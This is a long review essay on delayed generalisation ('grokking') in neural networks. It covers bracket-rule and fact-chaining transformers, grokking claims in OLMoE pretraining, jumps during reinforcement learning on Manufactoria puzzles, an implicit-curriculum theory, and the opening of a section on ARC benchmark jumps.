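The two rules may still give different answers on other cases. An out-of-distribution test, which uses cases that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish the rules if their answers differ on those cases. Division modulo 97 has no cases beyond its table, but most tasks extend beyond the data that researchers train and test on.

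### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task in which two rules agree on all the training data. The input is a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets, and a small transformer has to accept or reject it. The EQUAL-COUNT rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The NESTED rule also requires that, counting from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$, the rules are

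$$\text{EQUAL-COUNT: } o(n) = c(n),$$

$$\text{NESTED: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j.$$

| String | Opening minus closing brackets after each symbol | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `((()((` | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | reject | reject |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject |

The training data contained 200,000 different strings. Half satisfied both EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, like `(()())`, and half satisfied neither, like `((()((`. The ordinary held-out strings had the same two types. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings like `())(()`, which a network should accept if it follows EQUAL-COUNT and reject if it follows NESTED.

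Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, varying the weight decay, number of attention heads and random seed. Every network got at least 99% of the ordinary held-out strings right. On the strings where the rules disagree, 66 networks always followed EQUAL-COUNT. Another 28 followed NESTED at least 90% of the time, but only three followed it every time.

The researchers think the results support the view that following a rule is all or nothing, because many networks fell into clusters with similar answers. That view seems too strong for the deeper networks. Only 53% of the networks settled near one of the two rules, even by a fairly loose standard that required agreement with NESTED to stay below 20% or above 80%.

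On unfamiliar strings, a further 18 networks accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. This shortcut would be right only 75% of the time on ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the strings that both rules reject, so the networks must have judged ordinary strings another way. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and the networks learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings. If so, a correct description of how a network works within the training range can be wrong outside it.

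All the networks mastered the ordinary strings within 900,000 training examples, counting repeats. Some settled on EQUAL-COUNT at about the same time, but those that settled on NESTED often did so much later. An ordinary accuracy curve would not show this later change because accuracy was already near 100%.

NESTED rejects every string in the test, so a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would get a perfect score without checking how the brackets nest. Early in training, many networks rejected most of these strings, although this rarely lasted. Adding correctly nested strings of an unfamiliar type would make the test stricter.

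### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

A transformer's attention has several heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. In some of the bracket networks, a head separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. Li and colleagues looked for such heads using only ordinary strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

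A network's depth, number of attention heads and weight decay predicted whether it was NESTED even better than inspecting its heads did, but only if the researchers already had results from other networks with the same settings. They scored each method by how often it ranked a NESTED network above one that was not, so guessing would score 0.5. The settings scored 0.95 and inspecting the heads scored 0.85. For combinations of depth and weight decay that were missing from the data used to fit the predictor, the settings scored 0.54 and inspecting the heads scored 0.73, so looking inside a network was most useful when there were no results from similar networks.

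A type of attention head can predict which rule a network follows without helping the network apply it. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with equal weights on all earlier tokens, networks with one type of head followed NESTED less often, as expected. Networks with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 points on average, and the effects on ordinary and out-of-distribution strings were only weakly correlated. An ablation therefore shows what a network relies on for the tested inputs, and the network may rely on something else for other inputs.

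### Sentence structure

This work builds on *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which found the same late change in networks trained on English sentences. One task was to turn a statement into a question, so that "The dog will chase the cats that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cats that can swim?" A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work here because "will" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary. They differ on "The dog that can swim will bark", where the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and only the second gives the correct "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

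The training data contained only sentences on which both rules agree. Networks quickly learned to handle new sentences of this type, and training would usually have stopped there. At that point, their average accuracy on sentences where the rules disagree was below 40%. With longer training, it rose to nearly 90%. On a second task, which required changing the tense of a sentence, average accuracy rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers fail at these tasks. Murty and colleagues attribute those results partly to stopping too early and partly to using networks with too few or too many layers, since networks of intermediate depth did best.

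They call the effect structural grokking, but they describe the rise as gradual. It resembles grokking in its delay. The plateau is also unusual, because the ordinary held-out score is already at its ceiling when the new ability develops and so doesn't jump.

The researchers also measured how closely a network's computation resembled combining words into phrases and phrases into larger ones. This resemblance increased during training in all the networks and was strongest at the network depth that generalised best. Even networks that failed the test grouped words in ways close to the correct grammar. They seem to have represented much of the sentence structure without using it reliably to form questions. Queloz and Beckmann make the same distinction between how deep a system's understanding is and how strongly it influences the output.

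Chance also affects which rule a network learns. Li and colleagues examined 79 networks that were trained to form questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on ordinary sentences. On sentences where the two rules produce different questions, some networks mostly moved the first auxiliary and others mostly moved the main one.

### Comparing facts and chaining them

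Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that the same kind of network can apply one ability outside its training distribution but fail completely to apply another. They invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. In one task, which He and colleagues later reused, the network had to chain two facts, such as who somebody's wife is and when she was born, without writing down the intermediate step.

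The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a chain. The in-distribution test used new chains of facts that had appeared in other chains, and the out-of-distribution test used chains of the facts that had appeared only on their own. An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data by about step 14,000. Its accuracy on the in-distribution test was at most 9.2% until then, but became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. The model showed no sign of success on the out-of-distribution test, even after 2 million steps.

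The other task was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is younger when the network has learned both ages. Again, some facts appeared in training only on their own. The network learned to compare after a long delay, and this time it could also compare people whose ages it had never used in a comparison.

Wang and colleagues found the reason by transplanting internal activity from one question into another. For chains, the lower layers find the person in the middle, such as the wife, and the upper layers then look up her birth year. The lower layers hold the facts needed for the first step, so the upper layers need their own copy of the facts for the second step. Training does not push the network to make that copy for a fact that never appears as the second step of a chain. With the out-of-distribution facts, the network still found the person in the middle but could not complete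 the chain.

To compare two ages, the network looks up both at the same time in its lower layers, then compares them in its upper layers. It needs only one copy of each fact, so it can retrieve a fact that has never appeared in a comparison as easily as any other.

The delay had little to do with how far the ability extended. In one run, the training data contained about 274,000 chains, or 7.2 for each fact that appeared in chains. Memorizing the answer to every chain along with the 40,000 facts would take about 314,000 entries, while the general method would take at most 80,000, enough for two copies of every fact. Adding more chains per fact increases the storage the general method saves, and the network learned that method sooner when there were more. Increasing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed made little difference. With 18 chains per fact, the network reached 96.7%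 on the in-distribution test before it had finished fitting its training data, with hardly any plateau. It still failed on the out-of-distribution test, as did the networks that learned after a long delay.

### Attempts to fix the missing second step

If the upper layers lack a copy of the facts, the network could use the same layers twice. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers improved out-of-distribution chaining. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. These networks first memorised the training data, then handled new chains of familiar facts, and finally chained facts they had never used in a chain. They could also handle longer chains than those in training, for example 10 steps after training on at most 5.

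He et al. had similar results with shared layers, but they doubt that the late rise means the network discovered a new way of reasoning. Their network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to identify the person in the middle for facts that had appeared only on their own, but its answers did not stabilise until after step 1 million. When the researchers added training questions that used each of these facts in both positions, the network learned to answer the test questions by the same route within 300,000 steps. They conclude that the network had built this route early for the facts it saw in chains, and that the long delay came from connecting the remaining facts to it.

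Networks with shared layers still often failed when a newly taught fact came second in a chain, so the ability was not fully general. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found a similar gap in a looped transformer that fitted its training data perfectly. The person linking the two facts was available before the second pass, and the network had learned to recall every fact in a single pass, so missing copies of facts could not explain the remaining errors. *DiscoLoop* therefore proposes making the intermediate result more like an ordinary input.

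Other evidence also suggests that the first step's result often arrives too late in the network. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment in which copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of failed answers. It also examines whether changing the training data alone could fix this in a standard transformer. But the two steps may not always happen in order. According to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), researchers have found cases where the final answer can be read from a network's activity earlier than the person in the middle.

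### A rule with one entry withheld

A network can sometimes infer information that isn't stated in its training data. In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues gave the network no ages for some people, only comparisons between them and others. For example, someone older than a person of 40 and younger than a person of 42 must be 41. When comparing two people with unstated ages, the network was right 99.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Its internal activity showed that it had inferred most of the missing ages.

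In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026), of the company Kortical, tested this ability on a task where similarity to the training examples leads to the wrong answer. The task uses a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise, a rule known as XOR. Gray withheld the output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. The pattern still appeared in the input, but the network got no feedback on its prediction for any cell where it occurred.

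Suppose the withheld pattern is 110. The right output is 0, because two of the three cells are 1. The patterns that differ from it in one cell are 010, 100 and 111, and all three have output 1. The three that differ in two cells have output 0, and the one that differs in all three has output 1. If a method lets each known pattern vote with a weight $w(d)$ that depends on the number of differing cells $d$, the support for the right answer minus the support for the wrong one is

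$$-3w(1) + 3w(2) - w(3).$$

This can't be positive if more similar patterns get at least as much weight as less similar ones. Gray proves related results for several standard interpolation methods, which predict new cases from similar ones. The ones he tested got 0% of the withheld outputs right.

The network had another source of information, because it predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next. A wrong output for 110 causes errors in neighbouring cells one step later, and the network did get feedback on many of those errors.

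Gray did 80 runs of 50 epochs, 10 for each possible withheld pattern, and counted a run as a success if the network got at least 70% of the withheld outputs right. Only 8 runs succeeded, and for six of the patterns none did. He then trained networks for 220 epochs, withholding one of those six patterns in each run, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All 13 failures involved two of the six patterns.

Accuracy on the withheld pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85%, then rose sharply. Below that level, the networks' other mistakes probably masked the errors caused by the withheld pattern. Random guessing between 0 and 1 would give 50%, so an accuracy near 0% means that the networks consistently gave the answer suggested by similar patterns. The jump therefore marks a real change in how they handled the withheld pattern.

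Comparisons on a related rule with wider neighbourhoods support this explanation. All 10 runs succeeded when feedback passed through all four steps. When the network predicted only one step, no run succeeded, and accuracy was about what it would get by always giving the most common withheld output.

Gray also tested whether networks could identify two unknown operations from their results. The network received whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ satisfying $(a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c = d$, and had to name both operations and apply them in a further calculation. Seven operations give 49 ordered pairs, and in each experiment Gray withheld one pair from training. The transformer averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%, and beat the interpolation baselines on every pair. The best baseline averaged 4.3% and reached 18.2% on its most favourable pair.

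The 18.2% figure applies only to this second task. The network had seen each operation in other pairs, so the test is closer to Wang's in-distribution chains than to a test of a wholly unseen rule. On the seven pairs for which Gray reports the comparison, a program that first estimated each operation from the training data and then searched all the pairs got over 99% right, so the transformer was far from using all the available information.

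These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. The title of Gray's paper is somewhat broader than the result, because the XOR networks were exposed to the consequences of the missing entry throughout training. They filled a gap in a rule rather than applying the rule to a new type of input.

### When the training data leave the rule open

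Some failures outside the training range may reflect the task more than the network. In the bracket experiment, both rules fit every training example, so the 66 networks that followed EQUAL-COUNT learned a correct rule for the data they had. The researchers deliberately left out the strings that would have distinguished the two rules. Those strings, which have equal counts but break the nesting rule, make up about 16% of all possible strings of 20 brackets.

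This objection is sound for the bracket task. Calling NESTED the right answer reflects the researchers' purpose, and the test is better seen as showing which rule a network tends to learn. That tendency depends partly on the type of network. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type that reads a string one symbol at a time, and every LSTM that mastered the ordinary strings rejected more than 60% of the out-of-distribution strings. But the objection also makes it harder to infer from a jump that a network has learned a particular rule.

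A change of modulus raises the same issue. A network trained only on addition modulo 113 has no examples to show what a symbol for modulus 107 means, so its failure there is weak evidence about what it learned. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, found that such a network can still help another one learn the new modulus. They trained a second network on 20% of the table for modulus 107 and also had it imitate the first network's output probabilities. The second network generalised quickly, whereas one trained without this help still failed after 30,000 steps. So the first network had learned something useful beyond modulus 113, but the second still needed examples from the new table. When the researchers instead continued training the first network on modulus 107 without imitation, it learned the new task quickly and soon lost the old one.

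Ambiguity can't explain all the failures. The shortcut based on the first bracket contradicts many training examples, yet 18 networks used it on unfamiliar strings. In the XOR task, Gray used an equation solver to check whether the training data determined the withheld outputs. The data always determined them with two steps, but not with one, and a typical row gave about 31 equations for 12.5 unknown cells. The 13 failed runs therefore had enough information to find the answer. Gray writes that some networks found a consistent alternative rule for two patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the solver's result.

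In the chaining task, the training data did not strictly require the network to chain the facts that appeared only on their own, but about 38,000 other facts followed the same rule without exception. The network completed the first step for the facts that appeared only on their own, so it had not simply learned a different rule for them. It failed to chain them because the layers that needed the second fact had no copy of it.

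## Whether large language models show the same jumps

Most of the delayed jumps described so far come from small networks trained repeatedly on a few thousand artificial examples. Developers train large language models, by contrast, on huge, varied collections of text, usually showing them each passage about once. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that grokking matters under such conditions. They call it an edge case, a phenomenon that challenges researchers' intuitions but doesn't appear prominently in practical applications.

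Researchers have found that grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and usually weakens as the dataset grows. They have produced it with other kinds of data, but only by starting training with much larger weights than usual. Miller and colleagues produced it on algorithmic data by encoding the data so that irrelevant inputs hid the useful ones. The curves also look less striking when researchers plot loss instead of accuracy. In ordinary large-scale training, the score on new data closely follows the score on the training data.

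A later result on modular arithmetic supports the point about size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compares networks of many sizes, each with ten random seeds. The range of sizes at which every seed showed a delay narrowed as the modulus grew. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay with all ten seeds.

Jeffares and van der Schaar still think grokking is worth studying as a test case for general theories of how networks learn. It has prompted researchers to look for measures that reveal steady progress beneath a jump. While studying grokking, Prieto and colleagues (2025) also found numerical errors in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and developed a more stable replacement.

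They object to explanations that fit one curve and predict nothing else. As a parody, they rounded networks' weights and counted how many were prime. In a published example of grokking, this count tracked held-out performance even though it was calculated without any held-out answers, but nobody would conclude that prime weights make a network generalise.

### Pre-training in nearly one pass

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten versions saved at equal intervals during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

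They had to redefine both halves of the phenomenon. OLMoE saw most of its text only once, so there was no small set of examples that it had practised until it got them all right. They count a passage $i$ as memorised from step $t$ if, at that step and every later one they checked,

$$\ell_i(\theta_t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell_i(\theta_t)-\ell_i(\theta_T)| \le \delta,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average loss per token on the passage and $T$ is the final checkpoint. In other words, the loss has to be low and stay close to its final value. They set $\delta$ to 0.05 and chose $\varepsilon$ separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of the sampled passages counted as memorised before the end.

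They measured generalisation with benchmarks in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. Before each test, they lightly fine-tuned the saved model to follow instructions. They also removed the 10% of test questions that the model seemed most likely to have seen in training.

This is a loose definition of memorisation. A model that could recite a passage would have a loss near zero, but in a check on the chemistry data, Li and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ between 1.5 and 2.0. At those losses, the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 22% and 14% respectively. They also acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has read it. They attribute this to the model combining what it has learned from other text, and note that earlier studies might have called it generalisation.

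With these definitions, benchmark scores were unstable early in pre-training and began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a certain number of passages. That number was much higher for mathematics and programming than for common sense and chemistry. The model never memorised most of its training data at the same time and later improved on most test questions at the same time. Li and colleagues say that such "global grokking" cannot be found in the pre-training of language models.

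They argue instead for local grokking, in which different parts of the data go through the transition at different times. To show this, they grouped passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, then paired the passage and question groups whose texts were most similar. In four pairs from mathematics, accuracy jumped well after the loss on the matching passages had flattened, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later.

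The way they formed the groups makes these leaps less informative. Suppose a model learns to answer 1,000 questions, 100 at each of ten checkpoints. Its overall accuracy rises steadily, by 10 points at a time, but its accuracy on the 100 questions it first answers reliably at the seventh checkpoint is low before that checkpoint and high from then on. A group selected this way will show a leap however gradual the overall improvement. The delay between the paired groups is better evidence, because the selection does not require the passages to come first.

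### Routes through the experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token. Li and colleagues recorded which experts mattered most for a passage in each layer and treated the list as its route through the model. Then they counted the changes needed to turn one passage's route into another's. If one passage goes through experts 3, 7 and 2 and another through 3, 5 and 2, their routes differ by one replacement.

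Early in training, nearly all passages took the same route. The routes diverged as the model memorised more, then became more alike after the loss on the passages had stopped falling. This convergence was strongest in the early layers, while in the final layer the routes grew further apart. A second measure compares the experts chosen for a single passage in neighbouring layers, and these choices also became more consistent. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to encode its training data in ways that several passages could share.

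Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 for the differences between routes and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency across layers. Training loss had no such reliable relationship with accuracy. But these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Almost any quantity that changes steadily over the same period would correlate strongly with accuracy, as the prime-number parody illustrates.

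Li and colleagues found that the routes for passages about mathematics and passages of code did not become steadily more alike during training, so the convergence seems to be specific to related texts rather than a general effect of training. They did not test whether altering the routes changes accuracy. They also prove that simpler routing gives a tighter upper limit on a model's error, but the proof assumes a fixed router, so it doesn't describe how routes change during training.

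### A shared delay and a shared name

In modular addition, the network answered its training sums correctly but failed on other sums of the same kind. OLMoE was trained to predict text but tested on answering questions after further tuning, so a lag between training and test performance could just mean that answering the questions takes additional skills. A closer comparison would be between the model's loss on passages it was trained on and its loss on passages from the same source that were left out of training. When most of the training text is used only once, these two losses should be similar, so there would be little of the gap that defines grokking in the original sense.

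I would therefore call the OLMoE result delayed improvement on benchmarks. It shows that a model can keep improving after its loss on some of the text has levelled off, and the routing measures suggest that its internal organisation keeps changing too. In modular addition, stored answers were masking a general method, but the OLMoE result doesn't show that this happened in a language model.

Other researchers use the name "grokking" more cautiously. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed learning of grammar using pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and calls the effect an analogue. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports models whose performance peaked, declined and then rose again during repeated training on the same data. It calls this "reminiscent of" grokking and suggests that the later rise might reflect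 the discovery of general patterns, but leaves that possibility for further study.

Language models can change abruptly during pre-training without any delay after memorisation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that Olsson and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers and found an abrupt change in every one with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Using the earlier text in the prompt lowered the models' loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 afterwards. Induction heads formed at the same time. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, so after "Gene Finley … Gene" they predict "Finley".

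The formation of induction heads is a better example than the OLMoE result of a language model acquiring a new method, because their mechanism is known and they work on names the model has never seen. But induction heads only continue repeated patterns, so their appearance is little evidence about harder tasks.

### Learning from rewards

Much recent discussion of jumps in language models concerns reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score is often 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 for anything else.

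Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained models with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training reinforces the successful attempt. If all sixteen fail, each reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, however close some of its attempts came.

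*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) includes a proof that a model can improve without any reward. The proof gives every token a constant positive weight, whereas ordinary GRPO would give them zero weight if all attempts failed. It also assumes that the current model, compared with a reference model, already favours better tokens at least as much as worse ones. This assumption supplies the direction of improvement that rewards would normally provide.

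Partial credit is a more practical remedy. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-2 Large had to copy text exactly. The average reward stayed near zero when only perfect copies earned a reward. When close attempts also earned some reward, the model was able to learn, but unevenly, with the average rising to a low plateau and then jumping to between 0.6 and 0.8.

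Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way do better than the original models when each gets one attempt, but that the original models catch up or overtake them when both get many. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. It will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries. If training raised its success rate to 90%, it would seem to have gained a new ability even if its method were the same.

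### A factory puzzle

Sun and colleagues therefore looked for problems that a model never solved, even with many tries. They took puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots according to coloured tapes. They translated the game into a programming language of their own, so models could not have seen solutions in that form. A program in this language can remove the mark at the front of a tape and choose its next step by that mark's colour, or it can add a mark at the end.

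In the main set of puzzles, called HAS, a program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (one blue mark followed by three red ones). Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. These 12,800 failures are strong evidence that success was rare, but they don't rule out a success rate of about 0.02%.

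When Sun and colleagues rewarded the model only for complete solutions from the start, it made no progress. They then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. The model's partial scores improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. After this warm-up, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model could solve all the test puzzles.

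The plateau still contained some signal. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, this would produce about one complete solution every 13 steps and around 35 over the whole plateau. The warm-up may have mattered mainly because it made these rare successes possible.

Sun and colleagues print the model's answer to the BRRR puzzle before and after training. The earlier program rejects a tape as soon as one mark doesn't fit, so it would reject RBRRR because the first mark is red. The later program keeps scanning after a mismatch and treats every new blue mark as a possible start of the sequence. This is a correct general method for finding a sequence in a tape. But the earlier answer included the same basic plan, which was to use states to record how much of the sequence had appeared, so in this example, at least, training taught the model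 to carry out a plan it could already produce.

Partial credit did not always help. On PREPEND, a harder set of puzzles in which the program must put a sequence at the front of the tape, partial scores rose a little, but complete solutions never appeared.

Training on other puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if those puzzles were related to HAS in a suitable way. After some basic puzzles, the researchers trained the model on either REGEX, where tapes must match a pattern, or COMPR, where colours stand for binary digits and the program compares numbers. The two sets were about equally difficult. The model trained on REGEX went on to master HAS, while the one trained on COMPR remained at a low success rate. This suggests that the model carried over something about matching patterns, not just general familiarity with the programming language.

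### Transfer to new problems and later collapse

To test transfer more broadly, Sun and colleagues had the same model write programs that predict a bouncing ball's position. They trained it on six types of scene at the basic level, including rotating containers, moving containers and several balls at once. The untrained model could solve some of these, so they rewarded only complete solutions from the start. The success rate stayed near zero for a long stretch, then jumped to about 70% around step 200.

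| Test after training | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|
| New scenes at the basic level | 70–85% |
| Easy level (one step harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium level | 15–50% |
| Hard level | Under 10% |
| Combinations of two types practised separately | 60–70% |
| Special scenes with perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

The result for combinations is impressive because the model solved almost none of those problems before training. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that programmers can often merge the code for a moving container with the code for gravity. Combining two ideas in a mathematical proof may be harder.

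The harder levels have faster balls and containers with more sides, but the laws of motion are the same. If the model had learned to write an exact simulator, its success should have fallen much less. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure on periodic motion to the need for a new kind of solution, but a program that handled every collision exactly would get those scenes right without using the fact that the motion repeats. Those scenes also had a different prompt format, which may have contributed to the failure. The jump on the basic scenes therefore overstates how much of the physics the model could turn into working code.

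An ability gained in a jump can also disappear. When Sun and colleagues kept training the model on the same REGEX puzzles after it had reached a high success rate, its performance collapsed. Varma and colleagues, by contrast, had to remove most of the training data before a network lost its method for modular addition. Sun and colleagues recommend stabilising the training or stopping it early, but they do not establish what caused the collapse.

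### The implicit curriculum

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical account of plateaus in reward-based training. Their task starts with one of $d$ possible states and applies $L$ operations in order. The transformer can already carry out each single operation, and the part that does this stays frozen. The model has to learn which operation in the prompt belongs to which step, and it gets a reward only if the final state is right.

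A model can get a reward by following the whole chain correctly or by making mistakes and still landing on the right final state. Such a lucky guess is uninformative, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps before it were correct. Under certain conditions, the success rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d}+\left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L,$$

where $\Delta$ is the probability of the right next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. The first term is the rate of lucky guesses. The useful learning signal is proportional to

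$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

It is tiny when the model is too unreliable to complete a chain, and it becomes small again once the model makes almost no mistakes. Here are the values for chains of 5 and 35 operations, leaving out lucky guesses and supposing that $\Delta$ is the same for both lengths:

| $\Delta$ | Success, 5 operations | Success, 35 operations | Signal, 5 operations | Signal, 35 operations |
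|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Almost 0% | 0.016 | Almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.04% | 0.066 | 0.00008 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 3% | 0.059 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 70% | 0.0095 | 0.0070 |

At first, nearly all the useful signal comes from short chains. Training on them keeps making each step more reliable even after the model solves most of them, until the model can start to solve long ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because training moves from easier to harder problems without anyone arranging them in that order.

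Whether progress is smooth depends on the gaps between difficulty levels. Let each chain length in the mixture be $R$ times the previous one. If $R$ is large, the wait between 99% success on one length and 1% success on the next is, apart from logarithmic factors, of the order

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,C_B-1},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest chain, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C_B$ is a constant that depends on the frozen part of the network. The rise from 1% to 99% then takes at most on the order of $L_{\max}L/\eta$ steps, where $L$ is the length of the new chains. For large $d$ this is much shorter than the wait, so the theorem predicts a long plateau followed by a rapid rise.

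With a moderate $R$, the upper limit on the wait has a smaller exponent,

$$\left(1-\frac{C_B}{C_B+R}\right)C_B-1.$$

If $C_B$ and $R$ are both 4, the exponent falls from 3 to 1, and with 100 states the wait becomes about 10,000 times shorter. Longer chains then begin to improve while shorter ones still provide a strong signal, and the long plateaus disappear. These numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem concerns the limit of very many states.

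Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers and on language models trained to multiply. In one experiment, they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only for the exact product. When they trained it on five-digit numbers alone, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training problems covered every length from three to nine digits, it succeeded on shorter numbers first and then on longer ones. With only three, six and nine digits, it plateaued for a long time between lengths and never succeeded on nine-digit numbers. The small transformers' accuracy on chains of 35 operations stayed near zero when the only other training chains had five.

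These experiments support the predicted plateaus better than the predicted jumps, since performance on the hardest problems never improved in the mixtures with large gaps. The theory is also narrow because its problems differ only in length. A hard mathematical problem may require a skill that no easier problem teaches, and Huang and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover such cases.

### Improvement before the jump

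The implicit curriculum differs from the mechanism in modular addition, where memorised answers hid a growing general method. With the implicit curriculum, the model fails even on the long problems in its training data, so it hasn't memorised their answers. Training on easier problems improves a skill that the harder ones also need, but for a long time the skill isn't good enough to solve the harder problems completely.

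The formula $\Delta^L$ has the same form as $p^n$, the formula for exact-match scoring, so steady improvement in each step again produces a steep rise in complete successes. Changing the score doesn't change the model when exact match is used only for grading, but in reinforcement learning the score also determines what the model learns next, so partial credit can shorten the plateau itself.

In the model that Huang and colleagues analyse, the transformer learns a real rule, which matches operations to steps. It learns the rule gradually on short chains, and its performance on long chains jumps when it follows the rule reliably enough to finish them. Someone who watched only the long chains might wrongly think the transformer learned the rule at the jump.

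The theorem does not directly explain the jump in Manufactoria. Fewer than 1% of the model's programs were correct during that plateau, so it had mastered hardly any puzzles that could have driven hidden progress. A simpler possibility is that a successful method appeared early and spread slowly at first, then quickly, because the model had more successes to learn from as its success rate rose. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about 0.16% of the groups of sixteen attempts contain a success. That share rises to 15% at a success rate of 1% and to 81% at 10%.

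One of Sun and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They saved successful programs and reused them in training when the same puzzle came up again. The jump then came earlier, so the model must have produced some complete solutions before it. Examining the saved programs could show when the model discovered the method. If the early successes already resumed the search after a mismatch, as the later program for BRRR does, then the model had found the method during the plateau, and the jump shows how quickly the method spread through its answers.

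## Jumps on the ARC reasoning benchmarks between model generations

Sun and colleagues could use their saved programs to trace when a new method appeared, but outsiders can't do this with commercial models. They see a set of test scores for each release. Some of the best-known jumps in those scores are on ARC, a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet started in 2019. Because Chollet designed the puzzles so that memorised answers would be of little use, the jumps have prompted claims that models now reason abstractly.

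### What a solver has to do

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and a test grid. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to the test grid. A simple rule might be to remove the highest and lowest shapes and keep everything in between. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours.

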